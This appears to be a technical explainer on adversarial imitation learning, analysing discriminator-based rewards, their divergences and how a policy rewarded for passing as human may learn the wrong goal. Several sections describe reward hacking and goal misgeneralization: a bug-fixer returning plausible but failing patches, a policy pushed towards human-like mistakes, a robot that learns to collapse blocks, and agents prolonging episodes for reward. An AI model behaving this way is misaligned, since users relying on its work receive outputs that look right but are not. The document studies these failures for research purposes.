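# What a model learns when its reward is being indistinguishable from human data

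## Background: rewarding a model for passing as human

Adversarial imitation trains an AI system on recorded examples of human work. One model produces outputs, and a second model estimates how likely each output is to have come from a person. The higher the estimate, the more reward the first model receives. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an output good, but this also causes its main difficulty, which is that it is far from obvious what goal the first model learns.

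*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reward to bug fixing. It uses about 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each with its problem statement, a set of tests and a person's fix. A language model reads the problem and the faulty program and writes its own fix. A second model reads the same material and one of the two fixes, then outputs a probability that a person wrote that fix. In the simplest version of the set-up, this probability is the language model's reward. Training makes high-reward fixes more likely while also teaching the second model to better distinguish the language model's fixes from people's.

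One program in the collection has two bugs. It sorts a list with Python's `.sort()` and stores the result, but `.sort()` returns `None`, so the program loses the list. It also uses `^` where it needs `**`, the exponentiation operator. One model's patch fixed only the second bug. That patch changes a few characters, keeps the original variable names and looks much like a programmer's quick repair, but the program still crashes. Another model's patch was barely longer and fixed both bugs. A judge that considers only the form of an edit has little basis for preferring one patch to the other.

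### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. *Reinforcement learning* methods let the policy act, score the result, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.

The usual mathematical frame is the *Markov decision process*. As Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the frame has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and *transition dynamics*, which fix the probability of each next state once the policy has acted. The last ingredient is a *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected value of

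$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t).$$

In reinforcement learning, a walking robot's states might be its joint positions and speeds, its actions motor commands, and its dynamics physics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in the same terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics are trivial because each new token is just added to the end. With a discount factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300; a lower factor favours shorter answers. For text, the reward is missing, because an essay has no equivalent of the rule that decides who has won a board game.

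One further quantity matters for everything mathematical that follows. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches an expert's occupancy measure has matched the expert's behaviour. A growing text never returns to an earlier state, so with no discounting, the occupancy measure of an opening and a next token is the probability that the policy writes that opening and then that token.

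*Demonstrations* are the recorded outputs that the policy's outputs are compared against. People wrote them in the bug-fixing case, but in other experiments they come from a stronger model or an answer key, which changes what "passing as human" can mean. The second model, which estimates whether an output came from the demonstrations or from the policy, is the *discriminator*; some papers call it a judge or a critic. Experimenters choose the discriminator's input with a function called a *feature map*. Damani and colleagues use one that removes the policy's reasoning and leaves only the finished code.

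A *verifier* is an automatic check of correctness, such as a unit test or an answer key. It ignores style, while a discriminator doesn't measure correctness directly. Damani and colleagues' full method multiplies the two signals, so a fix earns the discriminator's probability as its reward if it passes the tests and nothing otherwise.

### Four ways to use human data

*Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of the demonstrations token by token, with no reward and no second model. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Its best-known weakness is that the model learns to continue people's work but in use has to continue its own, so a small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a second problem, for models that reason in writing before they answer. Demonstrations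 usually contain the answer but not the reasoning, so computing the probability of a demonstrated answer would mean summing over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many. The patch that missed the sorting fault came from a model that Damani and colleagues had fine-tuned on people's fixes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function under which the person's behaviour would be optimal, or close to it, and then trains a policy on that function by ordinary reinforcement learning. For bug fixing, the inferred function might award a point for each test the program passes and deduct a little for each line changed. Such a function would also apply to programs that nobody has repaired, which is a large advantage over copying. However, Yu and colleagues note that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour.

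In *learning from preference comparisons*, people choose between outputs. For example, a programmer picks the better of two fixes, and a reward model learns to predict such choices and then scores new fixes. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chat assistants. A comparison gives explicit information about quality, which a demonstration does not, and a person can recognise a better fix than they could have written. But making the comparisons takes people time and costs money.

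The *discriminator reward* needs only demonstrations, as fine-tuning does, but it scores the policy's own attempts, as reinforcement learning does. It scores them only on whether they look human-written. The reward can also change during training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies a related setting where one language model learns from another's answers, makes explicit that the reward is a function of the policy's outputs as well as the demonstrations. Suppose the policy fills its code with comments and people rarely do. The discriminator learns to give code with many comments lower scores, the policy stops writing them, and comments then stop affecting the score. A discriminator may therefore score the same fix differently at different points in training, whereas a preference-based reward model gives it the same score throughout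 once its developers freeze the model.

### From images to robots to language models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the game between two models in 2014. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, they proposed training a generator to cause a discriminator to make mistakes. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, where competition pushes both to improve. The method's early successes were in generating images.

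Ho and Ermon applied the idea to control two years later. Their learner moved simulated bodies, and the discriminator compared its states and actions with an expert's. They wanted a faster alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, which had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem again and again, even though its users often wanted only a policy that acted like the expert. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, learns the policy directly. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2017, was designed to recover the reward function as well.

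Language was harder to train this way than images. An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel, but those gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a token. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished text. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) lists several attempts between 2018 and 2021, on recurrent networks and small pretrained language models. Meanwhile, preference-based reward models became a standard tool, and later pipelines for training models to reason used verifiers.

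Verifiers work only where a program can check the answer, which is the main reason discriminators returned in 2025. That November, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model against a discriminator that compared its replies with those of GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model whose text was available but whose internals were not. The same month, Cai and colleagues published a method in which the critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's side by side and may declare a tie. Damani and colleagues then combined a discriminator with a verifier. In October 2026, Bou and colleagues made the discriminator's probability the only task reward, on problems ranging from four-digit multiplication to abstracts for medical research grants.

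Bou and colleagues also explain why an old idea might work better now. A weak discriminator may never learn to use anything beyond length and formatting. They suggest that a capable language model in the same role can act as a curriculum. Once the policy has matched the superficial features of the demonstrations, those features no longer help to tell the two apart, so the discriminator has to use deeper ones. These may not be the features the demonstrators cared about.

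### Three senses of "objective"

The claim that such a model "has the objective of seeming human" can mean three things, and only one of them follows from the description of the training.

The *training objective* is the quantity that the training procedure pushes up or down. Engineers choose it and can write it down. For the simple version of the bug fixer, it is the average probability the current discriminator assigns to a person having written the policy's fixes.

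The *recovered reward* is a fixed function extracted from the trained discriminator for later use, for example to rank another model's fixes or to train a new policy on a different programming language. Many methods never produce one. When a method does, how useful the function is depends on whether the discriminator learned something about good fixes or about patterns in the output of the one policy it trained against.

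The *pursued goal* is what the finished system acts to bring about, including in situations unlike its training. Engineers do not choose it directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains that training selects a model by its outputs on the training data, so any internal goal that produces good outputs there will do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and that those computations need not have been about reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may end up with goals about rubbish and bins. Rewarding a system for X therefore doesn't show that it pursues X. The argument does not determine which goal a given system will have, and Turner allows that reward itself can sometimes become the goal.

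Small experiments show this gap. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In unfamiliar levels the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it no longer went for the coin. A case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is closer to this report's subject. The designers wanted an agent to travel to rewarding points, and a second agent demonstrated the route. The first agent learned to imitate the demonstrator instead. The two goals produce the same path when the demonstrator is good, but an imitator will also follow a bad demonstrator along the wrong path.

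The intended goal, the training objective and the recovered reward can also differ for the bug fixer. The designers' *intended goal* is a working program with little disturbance to the surrounding code. Suppose one human fix in twenty leaves a bug behind. A policy that matches people perfectly will also leave a bug behind one time in twenty, even though it fully satisfies the training objective. The recovered reward can go wrong for a different reason. If the discriminator has learned mainly that this policy writes too many comments, its scores will be of little use for ranking fixes from a model that writes none.

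The model might learn to pursue either of two goals, "make the program work with a small change" or "make a change that looks like a person's". On short contest programs, both goals lead to nearly the same patches, so training does little to favor one over the other. But if a user submits a program that only a complete rewrite can fix, a model with the first goal rewrites it, or at least reports that no small change will work, while a model with the second may return a neat, plausible patch that fails.

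This reward raises several questions. Which difference between human and machine outputs does it reduce, and what does a policy do when it cannot eliminate that difference? Can we extract a goal from the discriminator and reuse it, and could any amount of human behaviour reveal which goal produced it? Which differences does a discriminator detect in practice, and does the policy learn to answer correctly when trained without the answer key? Does it acquire people's errors and false beliefs along with their skills, and is its performance limited to theirs? If nobody can distinguish the trained system's work from a person's, how much can we infer about what it will do in situations where there was no human work to match?

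## How a discriminator's score becomes a reward

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes adversarial imitation as repeated rounds in which the policy produces new outputs, the discriminator takes a training step, and then the policy takes one. The difference this reduces between human and machine outputs depends on what the discriminator's score measures and on the formula that turns the score into a reward.

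### What a perfect discriminator outputs

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. People answer A 60% of the time, B 30%, and one particular wrong answer 10%. A policy answers A 90% of the time, B 5%, and the same wrong answer 5%. The discriminator receives 1,000 answers from people and 1,000 from the policy. For each answer, it outputs $D$, its estimate of the probability that the answer came from a person.

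People gave 600 of the A's and the policy gave 900, so the best estimate of the probability that an A came from a person is 600 out of 1,500, or 0.40. For B, the counts are 300 and 50, which gives 0.86. For the wrong answer, they are 100 and 50, which gives 0.67. If the policy's reward is $D$ itself, the wrong answer gets a higher reward than A, the most common correct answer.

The general formula follows from the way the discriminator learns. Its training maximises

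$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(y))],$$

which rewards high scores on human outputs and low scores on the policy's. A single output $y$ contributes $p_{\text{human}}(y)\log D(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to this sum. The derivative of that contribution with respect to $D(y)$ is

$$\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{D(y)} - \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}{1-D(y)},$$

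and it is zero when

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for their generators in 2014. Damani and colleagues apply the same result to text, where every probability is conditional on the prompt.

A neural classifier usually computes its probability from an unrestricted number called the *logit*, which equals $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. Substituting the perfect discriminator gives

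$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *density ratio*, an output's probability among the demonstrations divided by its probability under the policy. It is 0.67 for A, 6 for B and 2 for the wrong answer. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that the equation holds only if the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs. With twice as many policy answers as human ones, every logit would be lower by $\log 2$. Damani and colleagues keep the numbers equal by pairing the single human answer to each prompt with one drawn from the policy's eight attempts.

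Arenz and Neumann also note that the ratio of two distributions is easier to estimate than either distribution. Nobody can say how probable a given bug fix is among all the fixes programmers might write, but a classifier can estimate the ratio using only examples of human and model fixes.

The formula does not take correctness into account. The wrong answer scores 0.67 because people give it twice as often as the policy does, and it would score the same if it were right. The formula assumes that the discriminator can tell the three answers apart. A weaker discriminator estimates the ratio only for the features it detects.

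### Four rewards and their divergences

A *divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are equal. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, or KL(policy ‖ human), is large when the policy often produces outputs that people rarely produce, while forward KL, or KL(human ‖ policy), is large when people often produce outputs that the policy rarely produces.

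The logit is the easiest reward to analyse. Its average over the policy's outputs is $\sum_y p_{\text{policy}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}$, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so a higher average reward means a lower divergence. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses this to explain adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which rewards its policy with the logit.

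Damani and colleagues pay $D$ itself. With a perfect discriminator, the average reward is then

$$\sum_y \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)\,p_{\text{policy}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)} = \frac12 - \frac14\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sum_y \frac{(p_{\text{human}}(y)-p_{\text{policy}}(y))^2}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

The quantity $\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, so they conclude that using $D$ as the reward minimises this divergence. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are equal, to 2, when they have no output in common. In the three-answer example, $\Delta$ is about 0.255 and the average reward is 0.436, compared with 0.5 for a policy that matches people exactly.

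That conclusion needs qualifying, because the average reward depends on the policy both through how often the policy gives each answer and through $D$, which changes when the discriminator adapts to the new policy. A policy step accounts only for the first, because it treats the current scores as constants. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed for generative adversarial networks that such a step can reduce a different divergence from the one that the average reward suggests. The same is true when the reward is $D$. Let the *mixture* be an even blend of the human and policy distributions. The derivative of KL(human ‖ mixture) with respect to $p_{\text{policy}}(y)$ is $-D^*(y)$, so a small step on a reward of $D$ reduces that divergence and not $\Delta$.

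| Reward | Range | Divergence in the average reward | Divergence that a small policy step reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0 to 1 | Vincze–Le Cam | KL(human ‖ mixture) |
| $\log D$ | below 0 | KL(policy ‖ human) − KL(policy ‖ mixture) | KL(mixture ‖ human), "softened reverse KL" |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | above 0 | KL(policy ‖ mixture) | Jensen–Shannon |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | unlimited | reverse KL | reverse KL |

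The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of KL(human ‖ mixture) and KL(policy ‖ mixture), up to a constant factor. Papers differ on which reward corresponds to it. Ho and Ermon define their discriminator's output as the probability that the *policy* produced an action, and train the policy to minimize the logarithm of that probability. In this report's notation, that is a reward of $-\log(1-D)$. Ghasemipour and colleagues write the reward for the same method as $\log D$, which has a different effect.

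Shannon and colleagues tested the distinction on a problem small enough to plot. They trained a generator that could produce only a single bell curve to imitate a mixture of two bell curves. Each version of the training ended near the minimum of the divergence in the last column, not the minimum of the divergence in the average reward.

If a policy can match people exactly, the choice among the four rewards affects how training proceeds but not the policy it is aiming for. Shannon and colleagues' analysis implies that any reward that rises with the density ratio reduces some divergence of the same family, and all of these divergences are zero only at a perfect match. Close to that match, they also agree with each other, apart from scale. The four rewards can favor different policies when the policy cannot match people exactly.

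The route can still differ a good deal. These are the rewards for the 90/5/5 policy, using natural logarithms:

| Reward | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer | Any answer, after a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| $\log D$ | −0.92 | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.51 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | −0.41 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0 |

All four rank B first, the mistake second and A last, but they differ in where they are most sensitive. $\log D$ falls steeply for outputs that the policy overuses and is nearly flat for those it underuses, while $-\log(1-D)$ does the reverse. The logit is equally sensitive to both.

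A fifth reward shows why it matters that the reward rises with the density ratio $r$. Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to minimise forward KL, so they used the reward $-r\log r$, whose average is minus the forward KL. In the example, this reward is 0.27 for A, −1.39 for the mistake and −10.75 for B, so a step with these scores makes A even more common, although the policy already produces it too often. The reward worked well on Ghasemipour and colleagues' four simulated robots but poorly in a later comparison in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025).

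### Why bounded rewards are steadier

Reinforcement learning estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample of outputs, and one extreme reward can dominate the estimate. Extreme rewards are likely with long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens is 5% less probable for people than for the policy, the log density ratio of the whole text is about −51. With an accurate discriminator, the logit reward would also be about −51, while $D$ would be roughly 0. Since $D$ stays between 0 and 1, Damani and colleagues expect using it as the reward to give lower-variance estimates.

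They also chose $D$ because it is always positive. Their full method gives no reward to a fix that fails its tests, so if the discriminator's reward can be negative, a failing fix can get a higher reward than a passing one. The logit would be negative for every correct fix that the policy writes more often than people do. They compared $D$ with the logit, $-\log(1-D)$ and the square root of the density ratio, and only $D$ was both positive and bounded.

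A bounded reward flattens out near its limits. Log ratios of −20 and −51 both give a $D$ of about 0, so the policy gets almost no extra reward for improving from −51 to −20. An overly strong discriminator is therefore a problem. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the newest outputs falls below 80%. They also train it on a mix of recent and older policy outputs, because a discriminator that sees only recent ones can stop detecting old faults. They say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

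Chirra and colleagues' experiments give some support to bounded rewards. They had a language model propose formulas for turning the logit into a reward, and tested 200 of them by training policies on a simple version of the game *Space Invaders*. The winner was

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1],$$

where $x$ is the logit and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ is just $D$. This formula stays between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it left the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the demonstrator's than the best older reward did, and it also did better on most measures in other games and on simulated robots. That the bounds caused the improvement is their hypothesis, though, and another of their tests shows that bounds are not enough. Of three S-shaped formulas that all stay between 0 and 1, plain $D$ did worst. Their explanation is that $D$ still pays for near-random behaviour. At a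 log ratio of −1.8 it pays about 0.14, while the winning formula pays almost nothing.

The sign of the reward also matters in tasks where the policy can affect how long an episode lasts. If most steps earn a negative reward, the policy can easily lose less by ending the episode early. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is why the logit and $\log D$ did badly on their games. Wang (2021) compared reward shapes on simulated control tasks in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, and found that a positive logarithmic reward worked well on typical tasks, while a supposedly unbiased one worked well only on certain kinds. Damani and colleagues score each finished text once, so a policy can't gain by changing how many rewards it collects.

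### Inferring a goal and then pursuing it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal and then trains a policy to pursue it. Ho and Ermon proved that, in a standard formulation, these two stages together amount to matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state).

They work with a cost $c(s,a)$, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The first stage looks for a cost function that makes the expert look good and every other policy look bad:

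$$\max_c\; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi\, -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its actions are more varied. The *regulariser* $\psi$ penalises some cost functions more than others, because an unrestricted search could overfit a small set of demonstrations. The second stage trains a policy to minimise the cost from the first stage, with the same entropy bonus.

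The proof treats this as a game in which one side chooses costs and the other chooses a policy. A policy's expected cost is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, so the costs affect the outcome only through $\psi$ and the difference between the two occupancy measures, $\rho_\pi-\rho_{\text{expert}}$. The game also has a convex shape that makes the order of moves irrelevant. We can therefore let the policy move first and the costs respond. The worst response to a given policy adds a penalty of

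$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\text{expert}}) = \max_c \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c),$$

and the policy that comes out of the two stages is the one that minimises

$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\text{expert}}).$$

The inferred cost no longer appears explicitly. It acts as a set of penalties that rise for whatever the policy does too often and fall for whatever it does too rarely.

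The regulariser $\psi$ sets the penalty for a mismatch between the policy and the expert. If $\psi$ is constant, any difference lets the costs grow without limit, so the policy must match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon consider this useless in practice because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most states and actions, and a policy that matched it exactly could never visit those states or take those actions. Older methods, which allowed only costs built from a few hand-chosen features, can handle large problems but may fail to imitate the expert if the features are badly chosen.

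Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any cost below zero, and penalises cost functions that give the expert's actions a cost close to zero. With this choice, the penalty becomes the best value that a discriminator can achieve on its training objective:

$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

That is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. Generative adversarial imitation learning minimises it by alternating between a gradient step for the discriminator and a policy step small enough that noise in the reward can't change the policy much.

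They tested it on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained on a known cost function that the learner never saw. On the harder tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, which was reaching with a simple arm.

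Ghasemipour and colleagues later investigated why adversarial methods outperform cloning. With four demonstrations on a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, while adversarial methods scored 8,043 with a reward for reverse KL and 7,924 with one designed for forward KL. Because both rewards worked well, they attribute the advantage to matching states, which cloning does not attempt, rather than to the direction of the divergence. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much the choice of divergence matters in general. They say that testing this would require demonstrators who behave in several distinct ways.

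The theorem's final formula includes the demonstrator's occupancy measure but not the demonstrator's purpose, which matters for the question of what goal the training instils. For the three-answer question, the occupancy measure is the 60/30/10 split, including the mistakes.

### A reward that changes with the policy

The people in the example never change, but the reward for a given answer does. The table shows a perfect discriminator's $D$ for four policies:

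| Policy (A / B / wrong) | $D$ for A | $D$ for B | $D$ for the wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.436 |
| 67% / 33% / 0% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.474 |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.440 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The second policy never errs. It gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, the same proportions as in people's correct answers. Each answer earns 0.474, but its first mistake would earn 1.0 because so far only people have made that mistake. Training therefore pushes the policy towards making errors, although this raises its average reward only to 0.5.

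When a policy makes more mistakes than people do, the discriminator's reward favors correct answers, as a verifier's would. The third policy, which is wrong 40% of the time, gets 0.20 for a wrong answer and 0.60 for a right one. Once a policy's error rate falls below the human rate, the reward favors wrong answers instead. The average reward doesn't measure accuracy, since the policy that is wrong 40% of the time gets slightly more than the one that is wrong 5% of the time. Damani and colleagues' combined reward avoids rewarding mistakes that the verifier catches.

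No fixed list of values for A, B and the mistake could reproduce this table, so the reward does not define a fixed goal. Because the scores change with the policy, the policy has to change slowly. If the first policy fully optimised its current scores, it would answer B every time. The next discriminator would then give B a score of 0.23 and both A and the mistake 1.0. Arenz and Neumann note more generally that the reward can quickly become invalid if the policy changes too greedily, and that convergence proofs for adversarial methods cover only small policy updates. Damani and colleagues saw swings of this kind when their discriminator read whole stories. It relied heavily on length, which made the length of the policy's stories oscillate widely.

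When the policy matches people exactly, $D$ is one half for every answer. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that training a discriminator to optimality in this kind of method leads to this result, and describes a modified discriminator designed to preserve a usable reward. With an ordinary discriminator, all four rewards become constants, so reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring one answer over another. If a developer saved the discriminator at this point to grade another model's answers, it would score the wrong answer as highly as the right ones.

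The discriminator still affects the policy at this point, but only if it keeps training. Suppose the policy drifts to making mistakes 12% of the time. An updated discriminator lowers the score for a mistake to 0.45, which pushes the policy back towards 10%. A frozen discriminator would still give everything a score of 0.5, so nothing in the policy's reward would stop the drift.

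## When human behaviour cannot be matched exactly

If a policy can match human behaviour exactly, minimising any of these divergences leads to the same behaviour. Many policies can't, perhaps because a robot arm is slower than a hand, the network is too small, or there are too few demonstrations. Training then produces the closest imitation available, and which imitation is closest depends on the divergence.

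### A robot that learns to fail

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a small case of this in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks nearly the same as the person's failures.

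Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ and otherwise stacks slowly. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stack | 0.95 | 0 |
| Slow stack | 0 | $1-q$ |
| Collapse | 0.05 | $q$ |

The next table compares the two distributions for four failure rates. Jensen–Shannon is defined here as half the sum of its two KL terms, and total variation as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The last column gives the robot's average reward, $0.05q/(0.05+q)$, when its reward is the output $D$ of a perfect discriminator.

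| $q$ | KL(person ‖ robot) | KL(robot ‖ person) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Average $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ∞ | ∞ | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | ∞ | ∞ | 0.658 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 50% | ∞ | ∞ | 0.609 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 100% | ∞ | 3.00 | 0.593 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Forward KL is infinite at every failure rate because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never does. Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. It is finite only when the robot always fails, where it equals $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0 nats. As the robot fails more often, Jensen–Shannon falls steadily and the average reward rises. Total variation stops changing once the robot fails 5% of the time.

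An average reward of 0.048 is far below the 0.5 of a perfect match, but reinforcement learning compares the robot's attempts with one another. A collapse earns 0.5 when the robot fails 5% of the time and 0.048 when it always fails, while a slow stack would earn nothing in either case. A different reward formula wouldn't help. A slow stack has a density ratio of zero, the lowest possible, so any reward that rises with the density ratio ranks it last.

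Forward KL looks neutral in the table only because the robot has exactly zero probability of stacking fast. If it stacked fast once in a million attempts, forward KL would be finite, and it would be lowest when the robot failed in all the rest. Supervised fine-tuning in effect minimises forward KL, so it has the same fault.

Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to tell from the person when it always fails. Constant failure is strictly better for the robot only if the judge is scored on its confidence as well as its answer, as a discriminator is in training. If the judge sees one attempt, equally likely to come from either, and only has to name its source, the best possible judge is right 97.5% of the time whether the robot fails in 5% of its attempts or in all of them.

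The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the person never does that. Having the person operate the robot by remote control solves this if slow motors are the problem, because the person would then need ten seconds too. It doesn't help if the policy has too little capacity or training has got stuck. Christiano expects most realistic systems to be unable to mimic people exactly in any rich domain.

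The original poster in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raised another objection, that a good enough sequence predictor will learn every human behaviour it can, and that asking it simply to solve the task is just wishing for a safe general AI. The first claim is true of the robot but doesn't help, since the robot can learn only one of the person's two behaviours, which is failing. The second claim seems fairer to me, because a rule for copying people gives a robot no reason to prefer a solution that people never use.

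### Several human styles

In the block case, every divergence that distinguishes between the options favours failure. But when people have several ways of doing a task, different divergences favour different policies. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a demonstrator who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. A policy that outputs one steering angle plus a fixed amount of random noise cannot do both. It can either always go left or aim between the two and sometimes hit the tree.

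Here are the divergences for two such policies, with a crash rate of 20% chosen for illustration:

| Divergence | Always left | 40% left, 40% right, 20% into the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Statisticians call each cluster of common behaviour a *mode*. Forward KL is *mode-covering* because it mainly penalises leaving out what people do. Reverse KL mainly penalises behaviour that people don't show, so it is *mode-seeking* and the policy settles on one human style. Jensen–Shannon can be mode-covering or mode-seeking. In this example, when the crash rate is below 50%, it favours the policy that crashes, and above 50% it favours the other policy.

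Ke and colleagues tested this on a nine-square grid with an undesirable centre square, which the demonstrator avoided by going left or right. They listed every policy in a small set and computed the divergences exactly, so training noise could not affect the result. The best policy for reverse KL went round one side, while the best policies for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon went straight through the centre.

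They also trained policies by gradient steps on a simpler problem, where the demonstrator chose actions *a* and *b* equally often and never chose *c*. The reverse-KL policy chose *a* 77% of the time and *c* 17% of the time, while the other two policies chose *c* 22% of the time. In training, reverse KL clearly affected which style the policy picked, but only slightly reduced how often it did something the demonstrator never did.

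Ke and colleagues argue that when a model cannot match human behaviour exactly, it is usually safer for it to copy one style, because the demonstrator has already behaved that way. This suits driving better than fiction, where a model that always wrote the same kind of story would imitate human writers poorly.

Reverse KL rules out what people never do. This keeps the driver from crashing into the tree, but it also keeps the robot from stacking slowly, which makes it knock over its blocks. Because the formula contains only probabilities, it cannot distinguish harmful new behaviour from useful new behaviour.

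### Rewards that pay for time

The block-stacking robot earned one reward per attempt. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that when every step earns a reward instead, the sign of that reward can make imitation fail even if an exact match is possible.

In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, a person moves from a first position to a second and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Suppose a policy already copies this and its reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Both moves have a $D$ of 0.5 and earn 0.69, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total discounted reward is 1.38. Now suppose the policy returns once from the second position to the first before going to the goal. The move back earns nothing, because the person never made it, but the policy collects the reward for the first move twice, which raises the total to 2.05.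 They show that the detour still increases the total reward after the discriminator has adapted to it.

Positive rewards encourage the policy to prolong the episode, an effect called *survival bias*. Negative rewards such as $\log D$ encourage it to end the episode early, which is called *termination bias*. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the logit often produces termination bias too, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy behaviour and most rewards are negative.

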